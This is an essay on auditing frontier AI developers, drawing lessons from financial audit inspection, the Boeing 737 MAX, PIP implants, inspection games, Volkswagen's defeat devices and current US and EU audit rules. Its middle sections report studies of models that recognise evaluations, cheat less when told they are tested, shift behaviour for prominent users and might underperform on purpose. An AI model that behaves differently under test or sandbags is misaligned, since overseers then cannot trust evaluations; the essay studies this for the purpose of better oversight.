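The PCAOB's inspectors are at least separate from the firms they inspect and from those firms' clients. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of a manufacturer's employees act on its behalf in approving evidence that an aircraft meets the safety rules. The FAA supervises these employees and can choose to handle any approval itself. It depends on them much as the public depends on auditors, although they aren't external auditors.

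Boeing's 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, found that the FAA hadn't known enough about the software to judge independently whether Boeing's safety work on it was adequate. The agency had received information about MCAS in fragments. It could read Boeing's submissions and take part in test flights, but it relied partly on Boeing's own descriptions to decide what to examine closely, and those descriptions didn't make MCAS stand out.

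In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to react to an unexpected activation of MCAS and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. The US House Transportation Committee (2020) found that several Boeing employees authorised to approve evidence for the FAA knew about the test, but none of them told the agency. Their job was to protect the FAA's interests, but the warning went no further than them because they worked for Boeing. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

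### The PIP breast implants

The European Union relies on private certifiers, called notified bodies, to check the makers of higher-risk medical devices. National authorities approve and supervise the certifiers, and each manufacturer chooses and pays its own. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, checked the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants.

For years, PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. According to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, the certifier visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit in advance, and never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. PIP could hide the industrial silicone before each visit, but its purchasing records would have been much harder to reconcile with the gel it claimed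 to use. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants and surgeons had reported unusually frequent ruptures.

TÜV Rheinland has always said that PIP deceived it. The court held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, although they had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. So TÜV Rheinland could have done everything the procedure normally required and still missed the fraud.

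The German authority supervising TÜV Rheinland was even further removed from the implants. It could check whether the certifier had qualified staff and followed its procedures. A file on PIP would presumably have shown regular visits to a company with its paperwork in order. Finding the fraud required someone to cut open an implant or read the invoices, and the authority only supervised the auditors who might have done so.

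The EU has since required certifiers to make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years and to test samples of some devices. These rules improve coverage and exposure at the manufacturer, which more supervision of the certifier's files would not have done.

### An inspector for AI auditors

The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose could copy much of the PCAOB's design. AI auditors would register, and the inspector could revoke their registration. Auditors would have to keep their test results and notes for inspectors to read later. The inspector would choose which audits to examine, some of them at random, and a compulsory fee on developers would fund its work.

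The PCAOB's experience suggests that an AI inspector could publish an overall rating for each auditor and keep its criticisms secret for a shorter time, so that governments and the public would know more than investors do now. The inspector would also need protection from sudden changes in its budget and leadership. After the PCAOB had operated for two decades, a new majority at the SEC was able to remake it within about a year, and outsiders now can't tell whether falling deficiency rates mean that audits are improving.

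The small number of audits would be a problem at first. PCAOB inspectors look at 64 audits a year at each of the largest firms, enough to show that Ernst & Young's improvement wasn't luck. There may be only 20 audits of frontier AI in a year. If the number of deficient audits fell from four to two, the drop could easily be chance, so an inspector might need several years of results to tell whether auditors were improving.

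A government inspection body would also have to find inspectors. In 2004 the PCAOB's inspectors had an average of 12 years' experience in public accounting, and critics still complained that they knew less about current practice than the working auditors who had previously reviewed one another. Hardly anyone has 12 years' experience of testing frontier AI. Hiring the few experts away from METR or Apollo would weaken the audits the body was meant to improve. Borrowing them part-time would bring back mutual review, which gave auditors reasons to be lenient with one another.

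The hardest part of financial audit inspection to copy for AI audits is the standard inspectors use to judge an audit. PCAOB inspectors decide whether an audit is deficient by comparing it with detailed rules on what evidence an opinion needs. Accounting also has rules on what correct accounts look like, and restatements later show some of the audits that were wrong. DeFond and Lennox needed such records to test whether the added adverse opinions were correct.

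Government inspectors have no established way to verify AI auditors' most important conclusions. If an auditor reports that a model is unlikely to undermine its developers' control, an inspector can check that the auditor ran the tests it described and that the conclusion follows from them. But nobody has settled which tests would be enough. The absence of a disaster doesn't prove the auditor right either, because a dangerous model may go for years without an opportunity to do harm.

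An inspector in this position would be tempted to check whether auditors filled in the forms and followed the procedure, because it can check those things. Auditors would then put their effort into their paperwork. TÜV Rheinland's audits of the breast implant maker PIP show how badly this can fail when the audited company is lying.

Some parts of an AI audit do have right answers, however, such as whether a company counted its survey answers correctly or whether a safety filter covers a category of requests. An inspector could start by repeating these checks at the AI company itself, as the engineering colleges did with factory emissions in Gujarat. Besides seeing the auditor's files, the inspector would need a legal right to examine the audited company's records and models, a right that PCAOB inspectors lack. With that access, the inspector could also organise unannounced planted-fault tests.

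When a conclusion rests on judgement, the inspector could give the same evidence to a second team and publish both opinions. Any disagreement would show how much the result depends on the choice of auditor, though not which team was right.

An inspector that did all this should separately publish the share of audits with inadequate files and the share of planted or independently confirmed failures that auditors reported. The first figure would be cheap to collect and would cover every kind of audit. The second would cover far fewer cases, but it would be the only one that measured detection. If the share of inadequate files fell for several years while the share of failures reported stayed flat, the auditors would have learned to satisfy the inspector without getting better at finding failures.

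## How companies and models respond to being audited

AI developers can adapt to audits much as auditors adapt to inspections, so the detection rate can change while the rules and the auditors stay the same. In a hypothetical example, auditors find 80% of the failures that are easy to spot and 20% of the rest. If a developer's systems have 50 of each kind, the auditors find 50 of the 100. Over the next year, the developer learns what auditors look for and fixes 40 of the easy failures before the audit. The auditors then find 18 of the remaining 60, so the detection rate falls from 50% to 30% even though the systems are safer.

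If the developer had made those 40 failures hard to spot instead of fixing them, the auditors would have found 26 of 100. That 26% detection rate is close to the 30% they achieved when the developer fixed the failures, but 74 failures would remain undiscovered rather than 42.

### The inspection game

Game theorists study how people and organizations respond to being audited with a model called the inspection game. The model grew out of work on arms control in the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys its later uses in auditing and environmental surveillance.

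In a simple version, a company decides whether to break a rule and an inspector decides whether to audit. The company gains g by violating and pays a penalty F if caught. Each audit costs the inspector c, and the inspector values a catch at b. If p is the probability of an audit and D is the detection rate, then

company's expected gain from violating = g − p × D × F

inspector's expected gain from an audit = violation rate × D × b − c

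If violating pays, every company does it, which gives the inspector a reason to audit everyone. Once the inspector audits everyone, violating stops paying and companies comply. Audits then waste money, so the inspector stops, and violating pays again. The cycle ends only when both expected gains are zero and neither side can do better by changing course alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Setting the two gains to zero gives

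p = g / (D × F)

violation rate = c / (D × b)

Suppose g is $2 million, F is $20 million, and an audit costs 6% of what a catch is worth, so c/b is 0.06.

| | Detection rate 0.3 | Detection rate 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that the inspector audits | 33% | 17% |
| Companies that violate | 20% | 10% |
| Companies that violate and get caught | 2% | 1% |
| Violations found per audit | 0.06 | 0.06 |

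Doubling the detection rate halves violations and also halves the share of companies caught, from 2% to 1%. Someone who counted only reported failures would think auditing had got worse. The finding rate is also a poor guide, because it stays at 0.06 violations per audit however good the auditors are.

In the model, doubling the fine F to 40 halves the number of audits but doesn't change the violation rate, because the inspector responds to the higher fine by auditing less. A government can avoid this by committing to an audit rate in advance. With a detection rate of 0.3, auditing 34% of companies costs a violator 2.04 on average (0.34 × 0.3 × 20), slightly more than the 2 it gains, so every company should comply. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, reaches a similar result for arms control. If the inspector credibly announces in advance how sensitive its checks will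 be, the inspected state can have enough reason to comply. Audits would then find no deliberate violations, which would probably lead to proposals to abolish them.

False alarms weaken deterrence because compliant companies get punished too. If auditors with a detection rate of 30% also wrongly accuse 10% of the compliant companies they audit, and the penalty is the same, violating adds only 20 percentage points to a company's risk of punishment in an audit. The inspector would have to audit half of all companies, instead of a third, to make violating unprofitable.

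Avenhaus also applies the game to ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. In equilibrium, the fines should exactly cover the cost of the inspectors. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half the cost. Avenhaus suggests this is partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognise the inspectors before the check begins.

### Where AI audits depart from the game

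The companies in the game know what they are doing wrong, but real AI developers often don't, as with Anthropic's eleven-month classifier gap. A fine can't deter a failure that a company doesn't know about, although it can encourage the company to look harder for failures.

Avenhaus reports that adding accidental violations, such as passengers who leave their season tickets at home, makes little difference to his results. Including them could make a large difference for AI if most failures are accidental. If auditors examine every system and 10% of systems have a failure that nobody knows about, doubling the detection rate from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles the share of systems with a reported failure from 3% to 6%. Better auditing therefore produces more findings when failures are accidental, but it can produce fewer when they are deliberate. To interpret a trend in findings, a regulator would need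 to record whether each failure was accidental or deliberate.

Deterrence in this game also requires a large enough penalty. With a gain of 2 and a detection rate of 0.3, a penalty below about 6.7 would not deter a company even if auditors examined it every time. In a voluntary audit, the worst penalty may be bad publicity.

In the game, companies also know the detection rate. Nobody knows it for AI audits, so developers will act on a guess. If a government measured the rate with planted faults and found it was low, publishing the figure might encourage violations until the auditors improved.

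Finally, the detection rate D is fixed in the game, but developers lower it when they can choose a lenient auditor, and auditors raise it temporarily when they expect to be inspected. A developer can also move its risky conduct to places where auditors don't look.

### Road building in Java

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested what happens when audits become certain. The experiment covered 608 Indonesian villages that were about to use public money to surface a road with sand, rocks and gravel. Villages normally had about a 4% chance of being audited by the central government. Before construction began, a randomly chosen group of villages learned that auditors would definitely come and would read the results aloud at a village meeting.

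Olken used his own backcheck to find out how much money went missing. Engineers dug ten samples out of each finished road to estimate how much material it contained, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. The engineers also built four short test roads to learn how much material is normally lost without theft. Olken then compared each road's estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent.

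About 27.7% of the spending on the road was missing in villages without the promised audit, compared with 19.2% in villages with it. Olken puts the reduction at about eight percentage points across several analyses, though one gave only 4.8 points for the main road, which could be chance. Villages audited both during and after construction did no better than those audited only afterwards, so the threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than anything the auditors corrected.

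Raising the probability of an audit 25-fold removed less than a third of the missing spending. Villages that scored better on the auditors' administrative checklist did have less money missing, according to Olken's engineers. The auditors' finding rate also looked excellent, since they reported something in 90% of villages. But most of their findings concerned procedure, such as a badly kept expenditure ledger (50% of villages) or missing receipts (17%), and findings like these rarely prove theft.

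Village officials were rarely prosecuted, and the penalty that mattered was probably embarrassment or losing office. Olken's estimates suggest that missing spending fell to about 6% in audited villages whose head faced an election within two years. In inspection-game terms, a larger penalty (F) made the same audits more effective.

Some officials may also have switched to another way of profiting. The auditors checked the accounts and the road but not who had worked on it. In audited villages, relatives of village officials were eight percentage points more likely to get paid work on the project than in other villages, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely. Overall, about 30% of households had such work. Olken leans towards favouritism as the explanation, partly because officials' relatives were more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs, but he considers the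 evidence only suggestive. Relatives might instead be more reliable workers. An AI developer whose public releases get close scrutiny could similarly take more risks with models that only its own staff use.

Olken also tried inviting hundreds of villagers to the meetings where officials account for their spending, but this had little effect on average. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the data and found that involving villagers substantially reduced missing spending where no audit was under way, but not where one was. Official audits may therefore replace some of the monitoring that other people would have done. If employees and independent researchers paid less attention to a model because it had passed an audit, the public would gain less from the audit than the audit's detection rate suggests.

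### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen sold cars with software that detected when they were undergoing an emissions test and turned on the full emissions controls only then. The company sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. On the road, they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog.

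After US regulators certified cars, manufacturers had to check vehicles already in use, and the EPA tested a few dozen a year in its own laboratory. Yacobucci (2015) notes in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, a briefing for the US Congress, that neither programme indicated a problem. European governments, which relied more on their own testing before sale, also missed the defeat devices.

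Outsiders found the excess emissions by testing diesel cars on real roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, had heard that some European diesels passed their tests but polluted heavily in use, and it hired engineers at West Virginia University to test diesels in the United States. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted portable equipment to three cars and drove them around California. One exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. The third mostly stayed at or below the limit, which showed that a diesel car could meet it.

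Both cars that had polluted heavily on the road passed the standard certification cycle in California's official laboratory. Thompson and colleagues had started the road tests with warm engines, which normally pollute less than cold ones, and this made the difference even harder to explain innocently. The award for the project was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). Volkswagen later agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties alone.

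The engineers had found a discrepancy but not the software behind it, and they warned against generalising from three cars. It took regulators with legal powers to get an explanation. Volkswagen first blamed a software problem that it said a voluntary recall would fix. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* recounts that the company admitted in September 2015 that the cars contained software designed to cheat emissions tests, after the agencies demanded an explanation for the high emissions. That month the EPA announced that it would start screening cars for such software.

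In the terms used here, the official tests had full coverage, since the cars were within their scope, but exposure was close to zero. Running the same laboratory test on thousands more cars would have found nothing, because the failure, though not rare, never occurred in that test.

### Models that respond to the tester

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to defeat a test, but AI models can pick up differences between testers, or between tests and real use, without anyone intending it.

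Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *user awareness in frontier models*, describe Transluce's experiment on how models respond to different users. They presented Claude models with 280 identities, divided equally among well-known AI figures, unknown people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans.

Claude's stated confidence that it would act as it had said was 1.4 percentage points lower with the well-known AI figures than with ordinary people. Its estimate of its chance of solving hard problems was 1.5 percentage points lower, and it marked other answers 0.11 points lower out of 10. It was also somewhat more likely to reason before answering (by 4 percentage points in one task). Differences this small would seldom change an audit's conclusion.

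A few individuals produced larger shifts. When the user was presented as Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. Zhong and colleagues then tested her identity on 24 models from six families, and 22 of them also reported lower confidence. The people who produce the largest shifts may differ between models, since Askell ranked only 45th on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model.

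An auditor who is well known in AI safety could therefore see a slightly different model from the one the public uses. Ordinary accounts would reduce that problem, but if they used made-up names, the test couldn't reveal how the model treats a particular real person. Zhong and colleagues don't consider the changes they found obviously harmful, but they worry that similar behaviour could later lead a model to underperform deliberately in tests or manipulate powerful people.

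### Models that recognise a test

Recognising a test is a separate ability from recognising a person. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It said so in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. O'Brien warns that a model could hide a dangerous ability by doing badly on purpose, or could behave better than it would in real use.

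The ability to recognize tests can spread quickly. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of US models within a few months. A test that worked well on one generation of models may expose much less in the next, even if auditors run it the same way.

However, a model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily act differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that a model's stated awareness of being tested had little effect on its behaviour, while Aranguri and Bloom found that it made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests.

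*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its results when the stated purpose was right and worsened them when it was wrong. Some models may have failed because they misunderstood what the test was about.

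In a small experiment, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less when told it was being tested, a shift in the more worrying direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model cheated in 34% of runs on a task where cheating was tempting, but in only 7% when it was told, in one added sentence, that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Its predecessor's rate barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The blogger calls the work very tentative, and the comparison comes from a single task.

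A shift of that size would matter most in a short audit. In ten runs, an auditor has a 98% chance of seeing cheating at least once if it occurs in 34% of runs, but only a 52% chance if it occurs in 7%. Forty-two runs would raise the latter chance to 95%, but the auditor would still think cheating was about a fifth as common as it really was.

The OpenAI models looked less safe in tests than in use, and Fable 5.2 looked safer when told about the test. Auditors therefore can't correct their results by a standard margin. They have to measure the size and direction of the bias for each model, and perhaps for each kind of test.

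### Why a right of access may not be enough

A law can entitle auditors to query a model, read its reasoning and examine its internals. But if the model responds to signs of a test, the audit itself will produce some of those signs, whatever access the law grants. Reading the model's reasoning helps less than it used to, because the newest Claude and GPT models in Zhong and colleagues' study mentioned the user's identity or the possibility of a test in fewer than 3% of cases.

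O'Brien recommends deeper access, including to activations, partly because it could help evaluators see how a model would behave if it weren't aware of being tested. Anthropic's experience suggests that this access will help but won't be enough. The company has complete access to its own models, and it reviewed its audit transcripts with tools that read the models' internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction, and an auditor needs to know both to interpret the results.

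If a developer with full access hasn't published that estimate, an outside team with the same access may struggle to produce one. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

### Should auditors sample real use?

The engineers caught Volkswagen by testing its cars outside the laboratory. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that AI auditors similarly need a way to sample a model without the model detecting that it is being audited. Steinhardt doubts the value of having people review random real interactions, because such reviews can't reveal new problems before they happen.

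Road tests exposed excess emissions from Volkswagen's cars that laboratory tests had missed, but by then the company had been selling the cars for years. If an AI model could help someone build a weapon, discovering the failure in records of real use might be much too late. Random sampling is also a slow way to find rare failures.

Developers can observe real use before a public release, though. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a trial in which some staff used a model that works on its own for long periods. The trial revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed, and OpenAI suspended access and used what it had learned to build new tests. Auditors with a right to see records of such trials could find failures early without reading the public's conversations, although staff won't use a model in all the ways that the public will.

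Real use can also show how far to trust the tests. Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI has started to track the gap between test results and real use directly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring of training and real use, simulated deployment and adversarial auditing, because each method has limits. A regulator could require every frontier developer to measure the gap for each new model and let external auditors check a sample of the underlying records. Auditors would still need tests to look for dangers that haven't yet appeared in use, but they would have some idea of how reliable a clean result was.

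## What AI audit rules now require, and the limits on going further

No US law now in force requires outside audits of frontier AI developers. Illinois passed the first law to require them, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), in 2026, but its audits start in 2028. California has two new laws about auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one, and Virginia has ordered a study. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) already calls for outside testing. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the binding EU AI Act. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also calls for auditors, but has no legal force.

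| Rule | Who must have an audit | Scope | Access | Who pays | Who sees the report | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, yearly from 2028 | Compliance with the developer's safety framework, possibly with the whole Act | All "reasonably necessary" material, under the developer's security rules | The developer, but not according to the result | The developer in full; the state and the public with redactions | No inspector |
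| California AB 1405 | Nobody, but auditors must register from 2029 | Controls that a company needs to comply with state law | No right of access; auditors must disclose gaps | The client may | The audited company | A state agency, after complaints |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Risks of an AI system; the state must write criteria for auditors by 2028 | No right of access | The assessed company may, at market rates | Not fixed; the state gets a yearly summary of methods | A state agency, which can end an auditor's official status |
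| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody | A study of licensing for auditors | None | Not fixed | Not fixed | Not fixed |
| EU code | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models, with exceptions | Systemic risks of each model | Enough for sound tests | Not fixed | The EU AI Office; sometimes a public summary | No inspector, but the AI Office can test models itself |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Whether the company's internal controls work | Not fixed | Not fixed | A committee of the company's board | No inspector |

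None of these rules sets a detection rate or requires anyone to measure one. AB 1405 comes closest. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors who register must file their operating procedures, including the basis for any claims they make about the accuracy of their methods. Auditors who make no such claims don't have to provide this basis.

SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to decide which auditors have "demonstrated expertise". The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives only a minimum list of things for the agency to consider, so the agency could measure how well applicants detect faults by asking them to find planted ones, without a new law.

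Vietnam requires audits and independent testing of high-risk AI systems before deployment, according to Cooley (2026). The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to commission independent audits. The detailed rules for those audits define detection risk much as financial auditors do, but don't set a numerical level for it.

### Illinois audits promises that developers write themselves

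The Illinois audit duty applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and, with their affiliates, took in over $500 million in the previous year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the auditor needs access to technical experts in frontier-model safety. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, but the developer chooses the auditor.

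Law firms disagree about what the audit covers. Latham & Watkins describes an audit of compliance with the whole Act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) quotes wording that limits the audit to the section on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risk. If DLA Piper is right, the auditor has no clear duty to check whether the developer reported serious incidents to the state, because the reporting requirement is in a different section.

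On either reading, the auditor mainly checks whether the developer kept its own promises. The Act lists subjects every framework must cover, such as the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally, but developers set their own risk thresholds. A broken promise is harder to catch if the developer said it would delay any model giving "substantial" help with weapons than if it named a test score as the threshold. The Act also covers only catastrophic risk, roughly single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so it excludes most everyday failures.

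The reporting rules are even weaker. The developer receives the full report and redacts what it considers necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. State officials receive the redacted copy, and DLA Piper finds no explicit right for any state body to see the rest. If a company has 100 failures, the auditors report 30 and the developer redacts 10 of them, the state learns of 20% of the failures instead of the 30% that the auditors reported.

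The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. The Attorney General might therefore obtain the full report in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue.

Auditors can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, though the developer may make them read these versions on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect secrets, but they could leave a later inspector with few working papers to check.

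The penalties are small for companies this size. The fine is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, or 0.2% and 0.6% of revenue for the smallest company that needs an audit. If auditors catch 30% of violations and every one caught draws the maximum fine, a first violation has an expected cost of $300,000, and releasing a model a month early could easily be worth more than that.

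The bill had few opponents by the end. The Korea Times (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI backed it, and the House passed it by 110 votes to 0. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that John Curran, the Republican leader in the state Senate, had complained earlier that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Legislators then added requirements for auditors, and Curran became a co-sponsor. TechNet, an industry group, objected that the state would make private firms reach "highly subjective determinations". The amendments didn't fully resolve that objection, because an auditor still has to judge whether a developer has "substantially complied".

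### California's laws became narrower before they passed

California regulates auditors but does not require audits. From January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone selling or carrying out a covered audit to register first. A covered audit checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. SB 813 lets auditors apply for official status, which the state may suspend for conflicts of interest, misrepresentation or poor documentation.

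AB 1405 requires auditors to list anything within the audit's scope that they didn't assess, and any material gaps in their evidence or access. This would help readers judge whether auditors who found few problems had examined enough to detect them. But the law guarantees the report only to the audited company.

Enforcement has the same problem. The agency may investigate a registered auditor after someone reports misconduct, but few people outside the audited company will have read the audit. The auditor's employees may know of problems, and AB 1405 protects them from retaliation for reporting. But AB 1405 doesn't create an inspector who would choose audits and look for problems without a complaint.

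An earlier version of AB 1405 would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted version bans them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write two sets of audit standards, one for legal compliance and a more demanding one for safety. The final law relies instead on working groups, which must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts.

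At least one cut to SB 813 probably improved it. The original bill, as summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. More developers might have sought certification, but they would have had a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, a court may consider an audit as evidence but isn't bound by it.

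Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system for auditors, which legislators could take up in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. DLA Piper reports that another Virginia law, SB 384, requires officials to study whether such a system is feasible. A bill introduced in the New York State Senate in May 2026 would add outside verification to the state's existing AI transparency law.

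### The EU code and the White House accord

The EU code covers models classed as posing systemic risk under the AI Act, which normally include any trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers that sign the code agree to have qualified outsiders test these models for dangers such as help with weapons or loss of human control. Testers should have adequate access, computing power and time, with 20 business days suggested as enough for most evaluations.

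A developer does not need outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process. The second is when it searches properly and finds nobody qualified, so a shortage of auditors could legally exempt developers from outside evaluation.

The developer sends outside evaluators' reports to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the AI Act's rules on these models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In some circumstances the AI Office can also test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It could use this power to recheck an evaluator's work, but is not required to.

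The White House accord is much less specific. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page document calls for internal controls, a company team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into other systems. Desai points out that the accord doesn't specify who may act as auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest.

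Stan reports that each company agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December but has until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for its technical controls in place. The company and the auditor may therefore agree on a scope before there is a definite standard to audit against, and the company will write that standard itself. The auditor reports to the board committee, so the government and the public might learn nothing from even an excellent audit.

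### What Congress is arguing about

Federal officials already have a voluntary, confidential framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to publish the framework. Without the text, outsiders can't tell which failures the reviewers look for.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to make review mandatory. A Republican objection blocked his bill at the end of September (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). A single senator can block a bill brought up for passage by unanimous consent, so the objection doesn't show how a majority would have voted.

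Two other senators, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, have been pressing for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A bill they introduced in 2025 would have made developers give a federal testing programme their code, training data and model weights on request. Another Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By 29 September, bipartisan talks on a safety bill had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

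The main advantage of mandatory review is that developers can't decline to take part or withdraw when the results look bad. Government reviewers can also use classified knowledge about weapons. Opponents worry that mandatory review would cause delays and give officials a veto they could use against companies they dislike. Trump argues that restrictions would make the United States lose its lead over China. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report that he called the accord that top tech firms signed "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, told the reporters that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

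Whether auditors should need a licence is a separate dispute. DLA Piper describes a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license and supervise the auditors that developers hire. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, under which evaluators would need no licence. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, though the company said it would rewrite that wording.

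The case against licences is that there are very few capable evaluators, and a new licensing office might exclude small research groups that find unusual failures. The office might also end up judging paperwork, as an inspector of auditors might. But without licences to revoke, the government would lack the PCAOB's power to remove bad auditors. A reasonable compromise would be to register any evaluator that meets basic security and independence rules, and later remove those that do badly at finding planted faults.

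Anthropic's draft would also let the government block a model only if it could convince a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Auditors will seldom have evidence that strong. The standard could indirectly affect what they find, because they would have less reason to spend months on difficult investigations if their findings could rarely stop a release.

### Compelled speech and trade secrets

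In the United States, the First Amendment limits a government's power to make companies publish audit results. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in advertising if the requirement was reasonable and not too burdensome.

Opinions get more protection. A California law required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content, and to give the assessments to the Attorney General on request. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment, even though the assessments weren't meant for the public.

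These cases mainly limit rules on reporting. A duty to publish how many required tests a company skipped looks fairly safe under *Zauderer*. A duty to publish the company's own opinion of how likely its model is to cause a disaster is more vulnerable. In Illinois the auditor gives the opinion, which makes the rule easier to defend, but the company still has to post it on its website. A legally safer design would have the auditor report to a regulator, which would publish its own summary. Courts have not settled how these cases apply to AI audits.

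Trade secret protections also limit what governments can publish. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker's test data could be property, so the government might owe compensation for disclosing data it had promised to keep secret. It owed nothing for data the company submitted knowing it could be disclosed. Legislators therefore have more freedom if they set the disclosure rules before the audits begin. Even then, courts may reject the rules. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state their ingredient lists and allowed the state to publish them.

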